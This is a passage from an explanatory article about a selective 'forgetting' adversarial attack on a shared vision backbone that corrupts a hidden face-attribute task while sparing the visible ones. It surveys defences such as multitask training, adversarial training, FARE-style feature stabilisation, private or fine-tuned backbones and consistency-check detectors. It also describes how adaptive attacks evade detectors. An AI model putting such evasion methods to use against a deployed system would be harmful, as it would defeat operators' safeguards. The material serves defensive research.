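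On garment type, the same setting left the hidden task at 16.00 per cent and the two visible tasks at an average of 36.16. Dispersion reduction, which flattens the features without protecting any task, left the hidden task at 19.60 and the visible average at 47.43. The forgetting direction was therefore no more selective than dispersion reduction. When the researchers added the penalty, the visible average rose to 93.15 per cent, even though they also doubled β. Nearly all the preservation of the visible tasks here came from the penalty, and a penalised version of dispersion reduction might have done as well.

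### Replications and other networks

As of October 2026, there appears to be no independent replication of these experiments or peer-reviewed version of the paper. According to the University of Tsukuba's *Members of our laboratory delivered presentations* (2024), Nagaike, then a master's student, gave a talk with the same title at a Japanese symposium on cryptography and information security in January 2024, four months before the paper. The talk doesn't count as a separate test because its listed authors are almost all the same as the paper's.

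Guo and colleagues cite the work but don't run the forgetting attack in their main experiments because, they say, it uses different task definitions and settings. Their own attack requires the target task's head and labels, so its success is not evidence for or against forgetting.

Nobody seems to have tried the forgetting attack on a vision transformer. The closest test is the task-agnostic attack by Pulfer and colleagues, which had no hidden task to target and no penalty to protect the other tasks.

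Raising the typical change per pixel value from about 2.5 to 4.5 lowered PaliGemma's accuracy on yes-or-no questions only from 76.0 to 67.5 per cent. The amplified forgetting attack lowered accuracy on most of the face attributes to well below 50 per cent, but the two systems are too different for a direct comparison.

Backbone size may also matter. Pulfer and colleagues found that their attack worked better on smaller backbones, which they attribute to the smaller number of features. The transformers they tested have between 384 and 1,536 features, and ResNet-18 has 512, near the lower end of that range. ResNet-18 may therefore have been fairly easy for the forgetting attack to disrupt, and a larger backbone's features might stay closer to their clean values under the same budget.

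## What protects a hidden task, and what does not

Zhe and colleagues did not test any defence against the forgetting attack, and they leave to future work whether methods that protect ordinary tasks would also protect hidden ones. Nobody else appears to have run such a test, so the evidence on each possible protection comes from studies of other attacks. The task is hidden only from the attacker, so the gate's operator can use the lipstick head and its labels to build and test a defence.

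### Adding more tasks

A network with many tasks might seem harder to attack, because a pixel change that harms one task may help another. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, turned this idea into a theorem about an attacker who tries to raise the average loss of M tasks. If r_i is the gradient of task i's loss with respect to the pixels, the gradient of the average loss is

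R = (r_1 + … + r_M) / M

For a small perturbation of a given length, the most the attacker can add to the average loss is proportional to the length of R. Mao and colleagues assume that the gradients average zero and all follow the same distribution. The typical length of R is then proportional to

√[ (1 + (2/M) · Σ_(j<i) Cov(r_i, r_j) / Cov(r_i, r_i)) / M ]

The sum covers every pair of tasks. If the gradients are unrelated, the covariances are zero and the formula reduces to 1/√M, so an attacker can raise the average loss of four tasks only half as much as the loss of one. Correlation between the gradients weakens this protection. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the ratio for four tasks rises from 0.5 to 0.79, and it never falls below 0.71 however many tasks the owner adds.

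This theorem doesn't show that any particular task is protected. Suppose four tasks have gradients of length 1, all at right angles to each other. A perturbation of length r along R raises each loss by r/2. An attacker who wants to harm only the lipstick task moves along its gradient and raises its loss by r, whether or not the other three tasks exist. With 100 tasks, the attack on the average raises each loss by only r/10, but the attack on the lipstick task still raises its loss by r. Mao and colleagues note that attacking one task harms it more than attacking all of them together. The forgetting attacker can't compute the lipstick gradient, but also doesn't want to raise the average loss, because the visible losses are supposed to stay low.

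Extra tasks could still help indirectly if they led the backbone to learn features that are harder to disturb. Mao and colleagues tested this on indoor scenes with a shared ResNet-18. They paired each of 11 tasks with each of the other ten and attacked the main task of each pair with 50 steps of PGD and a budget of 4. In 90 of the 110 pairs, the main task did better under attack than in a network trained on that task alone. The average improvement was about 10 per cent. Segmentation improved with every partner task, and its score under attack rose from 13.4 to 19.3 when the partner was depth estimation.

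The count of 90 is somewhat inflated. According to the supplement to *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, the researchers tried two training weights for the second task, 0.1 and 0.01, and kept whichever made the main task more robust. The single-task network had only one attempt. If the extra task made no difference and results varied only by chance, the better of two attempts would still beat a single attempt two times out of three, or in about 73 of the 110 pairs. The low weights also make these networks different from the one in Zhe and colleagues' experiments, where every task had a weight of 1.

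Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, repeated the study with 935 combinations of tasks and found no reliable benefit from extra tasks. Any benefit depended on how the researchers measured the size of a perturbation, and strong attacks removed it. With two larger ResNets, 80 per cent of the two-task networks were more vulnerable to an attack on one task than the corresponding single-task networks.

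The next table gives their results for PGD attacks on one task of a ResNet-18 network. The numbers are increases in error relative to its clean value, so 0.82 means an increase of 82 per cent. The last two columns give the lowest and highest results when the network also learned one of four other tasks.

| Task under attack | Trained alone | Best partner | Worst partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
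| Depth, measured along the camera's axis | 5.61 | 5.28 | 6.88 |
| Depth, measured as straight-line distance | 6.40 | 5.93 | 8.31 |
| Surface angles | 10.82 | 7.43 | 9.48 |
| Edges where one object hides another | 22.57 | 12.93 | 19.29 |

Every partner made segmentation more vulnerable but surface angles and edges less vulnerable. Ghamizi and colleagues explain such differences with a second theorem, which bounds how much a network's overall vulnerability changes when the owner adds a task. The bound depends on the vulnerability of the new task and of the weakest existing task, not on the number of existing tasks. An owner who wants to protect lipstick by adding tasks therefore has to choose them carefully and test the result.

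The owner could also change how much each task counts during training, which helped against ordinary PGD but not against Auto-PGD, a stronger version that adapts its step size. When a network learned depth and segmentation together, adjusting the weights cut the growth in depth error under PGD from 5.74 to 1.25. Under Auto-PGD, the growth was 17.17 with equal weights and 18.27 with adjusted ones. The adjustment probably made the gradients less useful to PGD without making the network harder to attack. A defence tested only against ordinary PGD may therefore be much weaker than it looks.

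Zhang and colleagues found that attacks on the summed loss also make networks look safer than they are. The task with the largest gradients dominates the sum, so in their indoor-scene network the attack behaved much like an attack on segmentation alone. Their own attack divides each task's gradient by its loss before adding them up:

∇L_1 / L_1 + … + ∇L_n / L_n

On a network whose three tasks shared the whole backbone, the average damage rose from 67 per cent of clean performance to 109 per cent. Damage can exceed 100 per cent because some errors have no upper limit. So part of the apparent difficulty of attacking several tasks at once came from a poor way of adding up their losses.

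Adding tasks to a shared backbone can also expose each task to attacks on the others. Zhang and colleagues measured this exposure by dividing the damage to the other tasks by the damage to the attacked task. For attacks on segmentation, this ratio was 0.02 with separate networks and 0.46 with all layers shared. For attacks on surface angles, it rose from 0.17 to 0.53.

Extra visible tasks give the forgetting attacker more answers to preserve, but they protect the hidden task only weakly. Even 40 linear yes-or-no heads leave at least 472 of the 512 feature dimensions unconstrained. The extra heads hinder the attacker mainly if their weights overlap with the hidden head's.

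### Training on perturbed images

Adversarial training has a much larger effect than adding tasks. In Mao and colleagues' experiments on street scenes, adding a second task lowered the depth error under a 100-step attack from 10.8 to 9.7. Adversarial training on depth alone lowered it to 2.85, and the two together lowered it to 2.61. Adversarial training also worsened performance on clean images. The depth error rose from 1.80 to 2.24, and in a separate network for segmentation the score fell from 48.6 to 42.0.

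Adversarial training needs a loss for its training attacks to raise. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues bears on whether using only the visible tasks' losses would also protect a hidden task. They trained their fully shared network against attacks on one task at a time and then attacked each task in turn. The table shows the average damage across all three tasks, as a percentage of clean performance.

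| Practice attacks during training | Attack on segmentation | Attack on surface angles | Attack on depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 53.4 | 105.7 |
| On segmentation | 14.7 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| On surface angles | 20.2 | 10.6 | 25.5 |
| On depth | 16.6 | 8.4 | 14.1 |
| On the summed loss | 13.2 | 6.3 | 13.2 |

Adversarial training on any one task reduced the damage from attacks on the other tasks by more than half. A gate hardened only against attacks on its identity task may therefore also be better protected against attacks on its other tasks.

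However, none of these attacks tried to spare the other tasks. With linear heads, adversarial training on visible losses pushes the backbone to limit feature changes that affect the visible scores. It does not directly push the backbone to limit changes at right angles to the visible heads' weights, which are the changes the amplified forgetting attack favours when it uses its penalty. This training could therefore leave the hidden task exposed to a selective attack. Guo and colleagues' selective attacks still harmed adversarially trained networks, but those attackers had the target task's head and labels.

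The gate's operator can close this gap by including lipstick in the practice attacks. If the backbone is frozen, the operator can instead harden the lipstick head alone. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, takes a similar approach. It leaves a large encoder frozen and trains a small network on top of it with both clean and perturbed images, adding a penalty when the two versions of an image produce different representations. At the gate, this could teach the lipstick head to rely on features that perturbations barely change. The operator could also run the forgetting attack on the gate and train on the resulting photographs. This would protect only the lipstick head, though, so every other hidden head would need its own training.

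### Making the features stable

The publisher of a backbone doesn't know which heads other people will attach to it, so they can't use those heads' losses for adversarial training. They can instead train the backbone to produce nearly the same features for an image and every perturbed version of it within the perturbation budget. This limits the damage to all heads, including those that nobody has built yet.

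For a linear head with weights w, the reason is a short inequality. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

|w · B(x + δ) − w · B(x)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖B(x + δ) − B(x)‖

A linear head's score can change by at most the length of the head's weights times the distance the features move. Suppose the lipstick head's weights have length 1 and a visitor's score is 2 above the threshold. If no perturbation within the budget moves the features by more than 1.5, no attack within that budget can flip the answer. This holds whether or not the attacker knows the head, and whether the direction came from forgetting or elsewhere. With several possible answers, the same argument applies to the difference between two answers' weights. For a non-linear head, the argument requires a similar limit on how fast the output can change as the features move.

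The inequality describes the worst case, in which the features move straight along w. An attacker who doesn't know w usually has to move them further for the same effect. In the earlier example of a partly informed guess, the cosine between the attacker's direction and w is 0.18, so the features have to move about 11 to lower the score by 2. A backbone that limits movement to 5 would stop this attacker but not one who knows the head, so hiding the head and stabilising the backbone reinforce each other.

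Stability only matters relative to the distance from the threshold. A backbone that shrank all its features to a tenth of their size would also move them a tenth as far, but every score would be ten times closer to its threshold, and nothing would be gained. FARE, a method that Schlarmann and colleagues published in 2024, avoids this by keeping the original backbone B as a fixed reference. It trains a new backbone B̃, which starts as a copy of B, to

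minimise the largest value of ‖B̃(x + δ) − B(x)‖₂ over all δ within the budget

averaged over the training images. Since δ can be zero, the new backbone must also keep the old features on clean images, and existing heads should continue to work. The training needs no labels. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with TeCoA, which hardens the image encoder of CLIP with adversarial training guided by text, and proposes a way to train one encoder of each kind and merge their parameters.

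FARE's approach has spread to several kinds of system:

- *RLBind* (2025) applies it to the encoders of a model that handles several types of input, and reports more robustness with a minor loss of accuracy on tasks the model had not trained for.
- *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) hardens the visual encoder of a robot-control model against visible patches. One part of the loss pulls the features of patched images towards the original clean features, and another keeps the features of clean images where they were. The encoder then goes back into the system, and the rest of the model needs no retraining.
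- *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) hardens a component that turns an image into a sequence of codes from a fixed list. Features that are close enough together receive the same code, so a small leftover change can disappear completely before it reaches any task.

Another option for the gate, based on the tokenizer, is to have the backbone round its features to a fixed list of codes. A perturbation too weak to change any code would then leave the lipstick answer unchanged. But a perturbation that changed a code could make the features jump suddenly, and the rounding might discard details that the lipstick head needs.

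Hardening a backbone may give less protection to tasks the publisher doesn't know about. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) applies FARE to systems that learn to predict their surroundings and, unlike the original FARE results, finds it important to train on images from the task itself instead of a general collection such as ImageNet. Its explanation is that the encoder has to keep the information the task needs while filtering out the attacker's signal, and suitable images help it separate the two. The gate's operator can train on face photographs, but a publisher who hardened a backbone on general images might provide less protection for a lipstick head.

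Stability would block the forgetting attack at the step where the attacker changes the pixels. A copy of the hardened backbone could still forget lipstick, but the features of the perturbed photograph couldn't move far toward the target, whatever the value of β. This limit is only an estimate, because training normally searches for the worst perturbation with a method such as PGD, and a better search may find one that moves the features further. Stable features would also hinder a visitor who alters a photograph to avoid secret profiling.

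### Keeping the backbone private or changing it

The forgetting attack needs the backbone's parameters to create the copy, compute the change Δ and find the pixel changes that reproduce it. If the backbone is private, the attacker can't do any of this directly. An attacker who can query the visible heads can still submit many slightly different photographs and work out which changes affect the identity or smiling answers, but can't learn from those answers how to change the lipstick answer. The attacker would have to build a substitute backbone and hope that perturbations computed on it also work on the private one.

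An operator can't keep the backbone's parameters secret if the backbone is public and unmodified, runs on a device that its owner can inspect, or is trained collaboratively by participants who hold the parameters. If the parameters leak, the operator loses this protection until it replaces the backbone.

Fine-tuning a public backbone takes fewer resources and also makes it different from the attacker's copy, but the evidence on whether this stops attacks is mixed. Full fine-tuning largely stopped Pulfer and colleagues' task-agnostic attack, but not the attack by Lei and colleagues. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes that attacks built on a public encoder remain effective after fine-tuning. It aims to adapt the encoder once so that it stays robust across many later tasks, without losing accuracy on clean images.

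Nobody seems to have measured whether the forgetting attack survives fine-tuning. Fine-tuning would plausibly weaken the attack's selectivity before its general effect. Suppose a perturbation moves the public backbone's features by d and the fine-tuned backbone's features by d + e. A large d + e is enough to disrupt every task, but a selective attack needs d + e to lower the lipstick score without disrupting the visible tasks.

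In the earlier two-feature example, a visitor's features are 3 and 1, and the thresholds are 2 for smiling and 0.5 for lipstick. A change of (−0.2, −0.8) on the public backbone flips only lipstick. If fine-tuning adds an error of (−0.9, 0.4), the features become (1.9, 0.6). The gate gets smiling wrong and lipstick right, the reverse of what the attacker wanted. Lei and colleagues' attack may be less affected by such errors because it moves the features to those of a different image, whereas Δ can be small.

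The attacker's penalty may also protect the wrong heads. The gate's visible heads are fitted to the fine-tuned backbone, so an attacker who has only the public backbone needs to train substitutes. A perturbation that leaves the substitutes' answers unchanged may still change those of the real heads.

Experiments suggest that an attack on one network can also harm a separate network. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, attacked networks that find objects in street scenes. An attack on a network with a ResNet-50 backbone lowered the precision score of a separate segmentation network, which had the same type of backbone, from 19.8 to 1.5. But the two networks made different mistakes. The one attacked directly reported far more objects that weren't there, especially riders and motorcycles.

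An owner can also give the hidden task its own backbone, so that the attacker has no access to the features that the lipstick head uses. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, fully separating three tasks required 63.8 million parameters instead of 21.3 million. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the separate backbone should also have a different design. The same attack that almost disabled the ResNet-50 segmentation network lowered the score of one with a transformer backbone from 21.0 on clean images to 9.4. That is still a large loss, but the attack used a budget of 16, twice the budget in the forgetting experiments.

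### Checking the answers against each other

An operator can also try to recognise altered photographs and reject them. Chen and colleagues' detector compares two networks that describe the same street scene. One draws a labelled box around each object, and the other marks the object's outline and labels it. The detector works as follows:

1. Count a box and an outline as a match if they overlap enough, for example by 50 per cent, and have the same label.
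2. Divide the number of matches by the number of boxes, and separately by the number of outlines.
3. Combine the two fractions into a consistency score, using the harmonic mean, which is low if either fraction is low.
4. Reject the image if the score falls below a chosen threshold.

If one network finds ten objects, the other finds eight, and six match, the matching fractions are 0.60 and 0.75 and the score is 0.67. Raising the threshold rejects more altered images but also more clean ones.

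Chen and colleagues tested all 30 pairings of six detection networks with five segmentation networks on 1,000 driving images. They ran 40 steps of PGD against one network at a time. They measured success across all thresholds by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random clean image scores higher than a random altered one. This area was above 85 per cent for every pair, above 95 per cent for most, and 99.9 per cent for the best. The best pairs had similar designs. Attacks transferred easily between them but caused different mistakes, so the two outputs no longer matched.

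They also tested an adaptive attack designed to fool both networks, with an extra term that rewards agreement between the two outputs. The table gives each network's precision scores for one pair.

| Attack | Object detection | Segmentation | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On detection | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On segmentation | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| On both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
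| On both, rewarding agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The adaptive attack made the outputs more consistent, but they were still less consistent than on clean images. Even when Chen and colleagues put nearly all the weight on agreement, the area under the curve was 0.95.

These results come from conditions that don't hold at the gate. Each task had its own network, so the experiments didn't test heads on one shared backbone. The perturbation budget was 16, and detection became less reliable as perturbations grew weaker. More importantly, every attack targeted at least one of the two tasks that the detector compared.

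A selective attack on a hidden task keeps the visible answers correct, so a detector that compares only those answers has nothing to detect. In Zhe and colleagues' main face experiments, the amplified attack with the penalty raised average accuracy on the visible tasks to more than 99.6 per cent. Altered photographs might therefore look more consistent than clean ones.

The operator can include the hidden answer in the check, but needs something to compare that answer with. A box and an outline of the same car must agree, but lipstick and gender are only correlated, so checking the lipstick answer against gender would miss many wrong answers and reject some correct ones. A closer equivalent of Chen and colleagues' detector would be a second, separate network that also detects lipstick.

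Suppose the gate's lipstick head is wrong on 7 per cent of clean photographs, the second network is wrong on 10 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. They then disagree on about 16 per cent of clean photographs. If an attack raises the lipstick head's error rate to 61 per cent and doesn't affect the second network, they disagree on 59 per cent. The operator would notice this rise over many photographs, but one disagreement wouldn't prove that a particular visitor had altered a picture.

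The check would fail if the attack transferred fully to the second network, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, unlike two wrong lists of objects, which rarely do. The second network for the lipstick task should have a very different backbone from the first, even though similar backbones worked best for street scenes. Hiding the task does help the operator, since the adaptive attack needs both networks' outputs to make them agree, and an attacker who sees neither lipstick answer can't do this.

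### Measuring the protection

The gate's operator can test a defence by attacking the lipstick head directly, without guessing how an attacker would find the harmful direction. Any perturbation an attacker could find without the lipstick head is also available to someone who has the head, the backbone and the labels. If the strongest attack on the lipstick loss leaves the head correct on 80 per cent of photographs, the forgetting attack can't push accuracy below that within the same budget. The operator can't be sure of having found the strongest attack, so the test should include Auto-PGD or a similar attack as well as ordinary PGD.

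This test may underrate a defence, because it gives the attacker information that a real one wouldn't have. To measure what hiding the task adds, the operator would also need to run the forgetting attack on the defended network. The attack should start from a copy of the hardened backbone and use new values of β and γ, since an attacker who knew about the defence would adjust to it. It should also use photographs that weren't used to fine-tune the copy. If the defence is a detector, the operator should also record how many altered photographs and how many clean ones it rejects, along with the accuracy of each task.
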